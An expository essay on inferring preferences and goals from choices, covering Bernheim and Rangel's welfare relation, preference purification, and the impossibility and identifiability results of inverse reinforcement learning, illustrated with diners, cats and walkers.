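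Suppose the menus that list cake first have fruit on the back, and the diner never turns the page. If the waiter later asks her what was on offer and she can't name the fruit, an economist has grounds for discarding those menus. She always takes fruit on the remaining ones, so the economist can now rank fruit above cake. Bernheim and Rangel would call her choice of cake a mistake, meaning a choice in a discarded situation that conflicts with her choices in the others. Her error was in what she believed about the menu, and she may have chosen well given that belief.

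The evidence for discarding a situation has to come from outside the conflicting choices, such as a test of what she knows, her own report that she overlooked something, or a brain scan. Bernheim and Rangel are doubtful about two shortcuts. One is to go with whatever she chooses most often, but a restaurant can change that by printing more cake-first menus, and she may see the options most clearly in a rare situation. The other is to ask her which menu she would rather choose from. Her answer is another choice in another situation, and adding situations can't produce new rankings under P*.

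### When the effect of the order is small

Bernheim and Rangel also show that P* approaches the standard theory as anomalies shrink. An invented example makes the mechanism clear. Let fruit be worth 10 to the diner, cake 9 and bread 0. She reads down the menu with the first dish in mind, and switches to a later dish only if it is worth more to her than the one she has in mind by more than a margin b. With b = 3, she switches from bread to either of the others but never between fruit and cake, so she takes whichever of those two comes first. In general, x ranks above y exactly when

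u(x) − u(y) > b.

If the margin falls below 1, she takes fruit from every menu that has it, and P* ranks all three desserts. As b approaches zero, P* comes to include every pair of dishes with different utilities.

Their theorem covers a much wider class of anomalies. It assumes a compact set of possible options, a continuous utility function u, and choices that approach the maximum of u in the sense that, for any positive distance, every choice in every situation eventually lies within that distance of a best available option. Then for any option x and any ε > 0, P* eventually ranks x below everything with utility of at least u(x) + ε and above everything with utility of at most u(x) − ε. To see why, suppose u(y) ≥ u(x) + ε. Whenever y is available, the best option has utility of at least u(x) + ε. Once her choices are close enough to the best option, continuity ensures that their utility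 exceeds u(x), so she never chooses x.

This is the case of a shrinking error described earlier. A second diner who values cake at 10 and fruit at 9 makes the same choices as the first when the margin is 3. Their choices differ only once the margin drops below 1. P* therefore correctly leaves fruit and cake unranked at the start, because we cannot yet tell from a diner's choices which of the two she is.

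### Models of how she chooses

Other economists try to recover more by modeling the way people choose. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, use nearly the same formal framework, with a set of options A and a frame f. They define a relation like P*, but it is based only on choices between two options, so it can have cycles unless the choices meet further conditions. They warn against reading too much into such relations, because a person's reactions to frames often contain information that the relation leaves out.

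The diner exactly fits one of their examples, a "satisficer", who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If fruit is worth 10 to her, cake 9 and bread 0, and anything above 5 will do, she takes whichever of fruit and cake she comes to first. P* does not rank the two, but she isn't indifferent between them, so a restaurant that wanted to please her should put fruit first.

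In another of their examples, a person considers only the first n options that catch her eye and picks the one she likes best. Suppose cake is more eye-catching but the diner likes fruit better. She takes cake when she considers one dessert and fruit when she considers both. An observer who records only that she sometimes takes each can't tell which she likes better. An observer who also knows n can learn what catches her eye from her choices at n = 1, and what she likes from her choices when she considers everything. Since n is a rough measure of capability, the observer can identify her goal here from how her choices change with capability, because the model assumes that she always picks her favorite from the desserts she considers.

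P* can also miss a goal entirely. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who multiplies each product's utility by the number of advertisements for it and buys the product with the highest result. With enough advertising she will buy anything, so P* ranks nothing, even though her rule is simple and uses a definite utility function.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, want to infer preferences and mistakes together. They use bets to find out what a person believes, compare those beliefs with the facts, and then build a theory of her mistakes that also accounts for her other choices. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times. A person can choose a bet with a 45% chance of paying $1 if the next flip is tails, or one with a 55% chance of paying $1 if it is heads. She bets on tails. If she wants money and does not otherwise care how the coin lands,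 she must think tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Knowing about this mistake also helps explain choices that don't involve money. After six heads, the same person would rather get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the other way round. After six tails, she wants the reverse. Each time she attaches the blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so we can infer that she prefers blueberries. An economist who thought she just enjoyed betting on a change could not infer this.

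Similarly, the diner might choose by menu order because she believes that the kitchen lists its freshest dessert first, when in fact the order is random. An economist could detect this belief by offering her bets on which dessert is fresher. Letting her choose when she can see both plates would then show which dessert she wants when the false belief doesn't influence her, but only if the economist assumes that she makes no mistake in that setting. Köszegi and Rabin expect most theories of this kind to need such an assumption.

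Bernheim (2008) objects in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that different models of the decision process can fit the same choices but imply different preferences. His main example is a person who gives extra weight to the present whenever she decides how much to spend. In one model, this comes from an irrational attraction to immediate pleasure, and she really wants to save more. In another, she is truly more impatient than her choices suggest, and an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her save too much. The two models predict the same choices in every situation, so her choices can't show which model is right.

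Köszegi and Rabin point out that standard economics also relies on assumptions that behavior can't test, and they see no reason to prefer a far-fetched theory to a natural one. This is convincing for coin flips, since the coin provides a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Infante and colleagues similarly accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. But no such fact determines how much a diner should care about her health relative to the pleasure of eating cake.

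### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues mainly criticize what they call preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They find it in the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who want cafeterias to display food in ways that make customers better off by the customers' own standards. Sunstein and Thaler describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This definition helps a cafeteria manager only if a customer with all these advantages would choose the same food regardless of how it was displayed.

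To test that assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control but otherwise feels exactly as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows precisely what cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine which option is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, he can take it without making any error of reasoning. The preference for fruit or cake that the manager hoped to discover may therefore not exist.

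If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had that ranking all along. The possibility of a money pump does not establish this requirement. Infante and colleagues mention an agent that never trades, so nobody can pump money out of it, even though no single ranking of goods explains what it keeps.

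Savage, whose axioms appeared earlier, is a real example. When he first saw a version of the Allais problems, he made the usual pair of choices, which violated his own theory. He then rewrote all the options as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets and noticed that in both problems, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. The other eleven gave him a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he reversed the one choice that conflicted with this and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had relied on a third choice that he felt more confident about. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it does not show that he had the answer beforehand, or that someone else with the same two preferences would resolve the conflict the same way.

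They call the hypothetical chooser behind purified preferences an "inner rational agent", trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They argue that economists have assumed this agent exists without psychological evidence. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that no such agent is needed. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets, and his choice of cake is a mistake.

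Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been short of money in the cafeteria, he might equally have regretted having to take the cheaper fruit. Joe cares about health, appearance and small pleasures, and the weight he gives each depends on where he is. Asking him which situation best represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

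*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) gives a different defense of purification, arguing that it needs only structural rationality (whether someone's attitudes fit together), not procedural rationality (how she reasons). This may well remove the inner agent, but it is less clear that it identifies what Joe prefers, since attitudes can often be made to fit together in several ways, as the collector's three repairs show.

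P* largely escapes the criticism, because it does not assume that the diner has a hidden ranking of fruit and cake. Infante and colleagues call the unrefined version "rather unhelpful" for this reason, and regard discarding suspect situations as another way of purifying her choices. Bernheim later moved some way toward their view. In 2016 he wrote that true preferences are a fiction and that people probably weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose. He still kept P*, applying it to choices that rest on a correct understanding of the options. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 in such choices, he concludes that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, and does not look for a truer figure in between. He also warns that it is circular to identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences while inferring true preferences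 from choices that are not mistakes.

### Pooling the versions of an AI system

Bernheim and Rangel wrote about people, but their definition applies to anything that makes choices, including an AI system. Experimenters have also measured the effect of the order of options on language models' choices. The extension of their method below, which Bernheim and Rangel did not propose, treats the version of the system as another ancillary condition, alongside the order of the options.

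Suppose developers show four successive versions of a system the same dessert menus, with the desserts on each menu listed in every possible order, and record what each version picks. The choices in this example are invented.

| Version | Fruit or cake | Fruit or bread | Cake or bread | P* rankings from all versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fruit | Fruit | Cake | Fruit over cake, fruit over bread, cake over bread |
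| 2 | Whichever comes first | Fruit | Cake | Fruit over bread, cake over bread |
| 3 | Fruit | Fruit | Bread | Fruit over bread |
| 4 | Fruit | Fruit | Cake | Fruit over bread |

When all three desserts are on the menu, version 2 takes whichever of fruit and cake comes first, and the other versions take fruit. Version 4 makes the same choices as version 1. Its choices alone would support all three rankings, but they support only one when combined with the earlier versions' choices. Adding a version can remove a ranking but never restore one, because x ranks above y only if no version has ever chosen y when x was available, and a later version can't undo an earlier choice. If a fifth version took bread over fruit even once, no rankings would remain.

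Suppose each version has a consistent utility function for any given order of the menu, and the developers show every version every menu in every order. The pooled relation P* then ranks one dessert above another exactly when every version ranks it higher in every order. This follows from a theorem by Bernheim and Rangel about a person whose preferences vary with the conditions. Unanimity is a strict requirement, so P* may rank few or no pairs of desserts when the series of versions is long. A single early version that chose at random would remove every ranking.

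Even a good version may occasionally pick the worse option, because language models' answers often vary when someone repeats a question. A natural adjustment is to rank x above y if every version chooses y at most 1% of the time when x is available. The proof about cycles then rules out only cycles of fewer than a hundred options. The system would choose each option in a cycle at most 1% of the time from a menu of exactly those options, and those probabilities must add up to 1.

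Developers might prefer to discard the weaker versions, and leaving out versions 2 and 3 would restore all three rankings. Bernheim and Rangel's reason for discarding situations would justify leaving out a version that had misread the menu, which developers could check by asking it to list the desserts. But if developers' only objection to versions 2 and 3 is that they disagree with version 4, leaving them out is circular in the way Bernheim describes. Version 3 may have understood the menu and chosen bread over cake because its developers had trained it to avoid sugar.

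P* is a tool for judging welfare, not for predicting behavior, and a ranking that holds for four versions may not hold for the fifth. Prediction requires an assumption about what stays the same. If every version chooses as the diner with the margin does, with the same utilities and a margin that only shrinks, then any ranking that holds for the weakest version will hold for all the later ones, because a difference in utility that exceeds a large margin also exceeds a smaller one. But if the weakest version picks whichever of fruit and cake comes first, P* doesn't rank them and so gives no prediction about that pair. If training changes the utilities, as it may have done for version 3, even the rankings that P* does give can fail.

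A record of how a single version reacts to the frame is often more useful than P* for predicting that version's choices. When fruit or cake is available, an observer who knows that version 2 takes whichever comes first can predict its choice exactly, while an observer who knows only P* can predict just that it won't take the bread.

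## One pattern of behavior explained by opposite goals

A record of how an agent responds to every situation would let an observer predict all its choices, but it would not show what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for agents whose rationality is unknown. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward function

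They give the observer every advantage. He knows the environment, meaning the possible states, the available actions and how each action changes the state. He also knows the agent's entire policy π, so he would learn nothing by watching it for longer. What he doesn't know is how the policy came about. In the formal model, the rewards in a reward function R lie between −1 and 1. A planner p is a map from reward functions to policies. For every reward function the agent might have had, p specifies the policy it would then have followed. A decomposition of the policy is a pair (p, R) such that

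p(R) = π.

Suppose a cat is either indoors or outdoors, and every minute it either stays where it is or goes through the cat flap. Its owner finds that it always stays. He thinks it wants to be outdoors but has never worked out how to open the flap from the inside. In his decomposition, the reward function R is 1 for a minute that ends outdoors and −1 for a minute that ends indoors. His planner p picks the best action for any reward function, except that it always picks staying when the cat is indoors.

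### Every reward function fits every policy

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that maps every reward function to π. For the cat, this planner is "stay put, whatever you want," which is compatible with wanting to be outdoors, to be indoors or to use the flap as often as possible.

The proof relies on an extreme planner, but the problem is more general. The cat has four possible policies, because it has two actions in each of two states. Suppose the owner considers only four reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, 64 of these planners assign it the policy the owner observed. If he thinks all 256 planners are equally likely, the cat's behavior supports each reward function equally, and he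 learns nothing about what the cat wants.

To learn something, he has to consider some planners more likely than others. The probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

summed over all planners, and it has no value until he has chosen the probabilities P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

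### Explanations built out of the behavior itself

Three decompositions are available for any policy at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

- (p_π, 0): the indifferent planner p_π follows π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π is 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does. This is the same trick that makes any behavior maximize some utility function.
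- (−p_g, −R_π): the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are the negatives of those in R_π. The agent dislikes everything it does and does it for that reason.

Any other decomposition also has an opposite. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that it does with each reward function what p would do with the reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

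and the pair (−p, −R) fits the policy exactly as well as (p, R) does. For the cat, the five decompositions are as follows.

| Decomposition | Reward: indoors, stay | Reward: indoors, go out | Reward: outdoors, stay | Reward: outdoors, go in | How the cat chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the owner's | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Best action, but always stays when indoors |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always stays, whatever the rewards |
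| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward |
| (−p, −R) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Worst action, but always stays when indoors |

In all five decompositions, the cat stays where it is. According to the last, it wants to be indoors, makes the wrong choice whenever it is outdoors, and gets what it wants when indoors only because it can't use the flap. Although the behavior is the same, an owner who believed the first decomposition would hold the door open for the cat, while one who believed the last would carry it inside.

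Opposite goals can also explain the behavior of a sensible person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he probably does. Calling makes sense for either goal, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

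If we could see the procedure in Alice's head, we might be able to tell which goal she has. In one procedure, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But we would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behavior. It would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. That would probably show which goal she has, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people act on what they know.

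### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose someone has to act on the agent's behalf without knowing its reward function. The regret of a policy σ under R is the best total reward that any policy could earn, minus what σ earns:

Regret(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

For every policy σ, there is some reward function under which σ's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent that sees its rewards through a channel that may distort them in any way. An unknown planner hides the true reward function in much the same way as this channel.

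The proof compares R with −R. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R, and the highest possible total under −R is the negative of the lowest possible total under R. The policy's regret is therefore best − V under R and V − worst under −R, where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest possible totals under R. The two regrets add up to best − worst, so at least one of them is at least half of that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

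Suppose the owner decides where the cat will spend each of the next ten minutes. If the cat likes being outdoors, the best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Leaving it outdoors for all ten minutes gives a regret of 0 if it likes being outdoors and 20 if it has the opposite goal. Five minutes in each place scores 0 and gives a regret of 10 under both goals, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar two-state example, in which the best anyone can do is alternate between the states and lose half of the attainable value.

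The owner's expected loss may be smaller than this bound on the worst case. If he is 99% sure that the cat likes being outdoors, he should let it out, but the cat's policy alone can't justify that confidence.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. This preference is also the usual way around "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning works without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring simplicity fails when inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Their argument has five steps.

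1. A program for any decomposition (p, R) becomes a program for the policy with the addition of a short instruction to apply p to R. No decomposition can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few extra lines. For (p_π, 0), these lines ignore the reward function and set every reward to zero. For (p_g, R_π), they return 1 when an action matches the policy and then search for the highest reward.
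3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest decompositions that fit, to within some small constant.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, and doing it twice restores the original. The complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore differ by at most a small constant.
5. A reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational, is much more complex than the simplest ones.

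Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 50 bits. Every decomposition then needs at least 999,950 bits, and a degenerate one needs at most 1,000,050. The degenerate one is therefore within 100 bits of the shortest possible, so simplicity alone would give little reason to look for another.

The proof of the first four steps works for any programming language in which the conversions are short. This condition matters because someone could design a language in which the reasonable decomposition is a single symbol and all the others are extremely long. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though a language built to favor a particular answer would have to contain that answer already.

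The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support in three ways. First, a reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, as experiments on the Allais paradox show. A decomposition therefore seems to contain information about whoever made it that is not in the policy. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behavior for a very long time without finding one.

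None of this quite proves the step. A decomposition can be very complex without being more complex than the policy, which is also very complex. If a brain combines something like goals with something like biases, the shortest program for a person's behavior might do the same. The reasonable decomposition would then be about as short as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. A referee for the machine learning conference NIPS 2018 objected that an earlier draft of the paper assumed without justification that the biases would be complex even to someone who knew the policy. The referee also thought the constant might be too large for the results to mean much. A reply to the review persuaded the referee on the first point.

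The conjecture is plausible for people, mainly because they disagree so much about which choices are mistakes, but it remains unproved.

The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because if the reasonable decomposition were among the simplest, its opposite would be too. An observer who halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would consider the opposite about a thousand times less likely if it were ten bits longer. But there is no general reason to expect the wrong explanation to be the longer one, since "take the action with the lowest cost" is as short an instruction as "take the action with the highest reward."

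Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not affect the indifferent planner, which just runs the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it must run the policy once for every action it compares, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid the repetition. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out the three standard pairs, but not a pair that combines them by using an indifferent planner in some states and a greedy one in the rest.

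In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why this matters more for goals than for physics. Suppose invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Relativity is the simpler theory, but a physicist would make the same predictions with either one. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system would treat her very differently depending on which one it acted on. A commenter gives the example of an AI that sees that people who try heroin seek more of it, and concludes that people want heroin and that everyone who avoids it is making a mistake.

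### Why more environments do not help

Even when an agent plans perfectly, inverse reinforcement learning can't identify a unique reward function from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. The first is representational. The zero point and unit of a reward function are arbitrary, as they are for utilities, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A constant reward function also makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can exclude it. The second reason is experimental, because two reward functions that really differ may favor the same behavior in the environment the observer sees.

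Observing the agent in more environments can remove the experimental ambiguity. Suppose a perfectly rational mouse in a maze passes a water dish on its way to some cheese. It may want both or only the cheese. If the experimenter puts the water and cheese in separate arms of the maze and varies the distances, the mouse's choices will begin to show how much it values each. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of environments to learn everything about the reward function that behavior can reveal.

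This approach is still used. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner narrows down another player's rewards by creating different environments for that player. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if the environments differ enough, an inferred reward function can carry over to new ones even when it is not fully identified. But these methods assume something about how the agent plans, usually that it plans optimally or nearly so.

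Without such an assumption, observing the agent in new environments can't distinguish a decomposition from its opposite, because −p with −R always predicts the same behavior as p with R. Suppose the cat's owner props the flap open and the cat goes out. A cat that wants to be outdoors would do this, but so would a cat that wants to be indoors and always makes the worst available choice.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in practice in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents with various biases in small grid worlds, where a few squares carried rewards, and trained a neural network to act as the planner while inferring the rewards. When they began by training the network to plan optimally, acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 86.4% of the maximum reward. Without that initial training, the average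 was 2.6%.

The unprepared network nevertheless predicted behavior better. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the moves made by an agent that planned perfectly, compared with 63.6% for the prepared network. Its score of 2.6% was the same for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on what the agents did. It seems to have fitted the behavior mostly through the planner, much as the indifferent planner does. An account of an agent can therefore predict its behavior well in new surroundings but be almost useless for inferring its goal.

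### What people assume about one another

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. What Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. An observer who asks the agent what it wants still needs such assumptions, because the agent's answers are part of its policy. The observer has to assume that the answers are sincere and well informed.

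In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people very similar assumptions, so programmers can often rely on their own. His example is clickbait, which he roughly defines as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. This definition depends on people's preferences as well as their behavior. Programmers who label examples for a clickbait detector use their own sense of what readers want, even when they think they are only correcting errors. Armstrong expects relying on these assumptions to work less well in unfamiliar situations, where they may no longer fit. Programmers also have less reason to trust them when inferring the preferences of a cat or an AI system than those of another person.

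The theorem is general because it allows every conceivable planner, including implausible ones. It shows that some assumption is necessary, but not that the assumption has to be strong. Russell's minimal rationality, the modest assumption that people make the obvious choice when there is one, excludes an agent that always does the worst thing for itself. But it would not distinguish between Alice's two goals, since she acts sensibly in both cases. Armstrong's intuition in *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* is that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

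Later research has mostly accepted the theorem and looked for suitable assumptions. Shah and colleagues considered assuming either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows what it wants in some tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards and using it to learn how to infer rewards in other tasks. The cat's owner might put food on one side of the flap and see what the cat does. That would help only if the owner is right that the cat wants the food, and if the cat deals with the flap the same way when it wants something else.

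## Demonstrators whose bias is known or can be learned

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the impossibility result by making assumptions about how the demonstrator, the agent the observer watches, turns its goals into actions. Some assume a particular bias, while others assume just enough for a program to learn the bias from data.

### A walker who means to eat healthily

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop along the way. Another branch of the same doughnut chain is closer to where she started. A perfect planner would have gone to that branch if she only wanted a doughnut, and would have walked past the shop if she only wanted the café's food, so neither preference alone explains her path if she plans perfectly.

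Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. A reward that is d minutes away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1, the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut is worth 4. The café is five minutes away, the doughnut shop on the way is three minutes away, and its other branch is two minutes away in the opposite direction.

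| | Value from the start | Value at the door of the shop on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Doughnut shop on the way | 4/4 = 1 | 4/1 = 4 |
| Café | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

At the start the walker prefers the café, but at the door of the doughnut shop she prefers the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she expects her later self to rank the options as she does now. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences predicts that she would give in at the door. If a six-minute detour avoids the shop, the café is still worth 10/7 ≈ 1.43 to her at the start, so she takes the detour.

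An observer who knows that the first walker is naive and that k is 1 can infer how much she values the café. If it were worth less than two doughnuts to her, she would have gone to the nearer shop. If it were worth more than three, she would have walked past the door. So she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut once she reaches the door.

In a harder case, Evans and colleagues gave their program three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one reaching the café by a detour. Inference over preferences, discount rates and noise levels gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program's inference was that she preferred doughnuts and that the trip to the café was noise. Fifty people judged the same walks, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this isn't a clear majority,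 but it does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

When people weren't told about the walker's earlier lunches or what she knew, they were more likely to suggest that she didn't know about the nearer shop, or liked the second shop better, than that she gave in to temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower. Temptation explains the naive walk only if the café's value falls in a narrow range, such as two to three doughnuts in the example above.

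### Why a model of random slips gets her wrong

The standard model of random slips is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every available action a′. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

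A Boltzmann-rational agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and its most probable action is always the best one. Such a walker, deciding whether to enter the doughnut shop, would make the better choice at least half the time. If she goes in at nine lunches out of ten, an observer using this model must conclude that she values the doughnut more than going without. With β = 1, he will estimate the difference in value at ln 9, or about 2.2. A hundred more lunches with the same pattern will only make him more confident, because the model cannot represent a mistake that she makes more than half the time.

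The formula also fits an agent who makes no mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that economists derive the same probabilities for people who always choose the best option but know something the observer doesn't. The walker may choose the doughnut when she is tired, and her choices then look random to anyone who can't see how tired she is.

### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

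Even if the observer has the right model of the demonstrator's noise, the demonstrator's behavior does not fully determine her rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a model closely related to Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices. The size of the bonus, λ, sets the noise level, much as 1/β does above. The agent discounts exponentially, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is the discount factor.

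Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function makes π the agent's best policy and v(s) the total value it can expect from state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The observer can choose v freely, so there is one free number for each state.

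For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the observer has found a reward function that fits a walker's behavior. He can subtract 9 from every action that ends with her in the park and add 10 to every action that starts with her there. When she enters, the gain of 10 from her next action is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the loss. She would behave the same way, so he can't tell whether she enjoys being in the park and dislikes entering it, or has no feelings about either.

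A second walker with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 would help. To her, the later gain would be worth only 5 on the way in, so the altered rewards would make her more reluctant to enter. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward function can identify it up to an added constant if their discount factors differ, or if their actions lead to different places. The proof writes the formula above once for each demonstrator and subtracts, which removes the unknown rewards and leaves linear equations for the two value functions. The theorem requires that

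w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. (The tildes mark the second demonstrator.) In other words, apart from adding a constant, no change to the rewards can go unnoticed in both demonstrators' behavior.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an easier way to test this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With n states, a matrix built from the two demonstrators' discount factors and transition probabilities must have rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factors differ, the test is whether the available actions differ enough in which states they lead to.

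They also note that no number of demonstrators is enough when no action can influence part of the state, such as the weather. A walker may love sunshine for its own sake, but if she can't bring it about, that love doesn't affect her choices.

An observer who can choose the environments can learn from fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that first tries each available environment and then picks the ones likely to reveal most about the rewards. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. The main results assume a demonstrator who is optimal apart from a known level of noise. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

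Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows λ. If he doesn't, he can't determine the scale of λ, v and f, because multiplying all three in their formula by the same positive number doesn't change the policy. Suppose someone values soup at 10 and salad at 9, and λ is 1. She chooses soup 73% of the time. She would choose it just as often if soup were worth 20, salad 18 and λ were 2. A second demonstrator doesn't help, because the same multiplication leaves both policies unchanged.

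This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to know which option is better, but it matters more when comparing two versions of an agent. If a later version chooses soup 88% of the time, it may care twice as much about the difference, or its choices may be half as noisy. Capable agents often choose more consistently, so an observer could easily mistake fewer errors for stronger preferences.

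### Which wrong assumptions do harm

No model of a person's biases will be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a wrong model still gives a usable answer. Roughly, they call a model robust to an error if every reward function an observer could infer with the model is equivalent to the true one for the observer's purposes.

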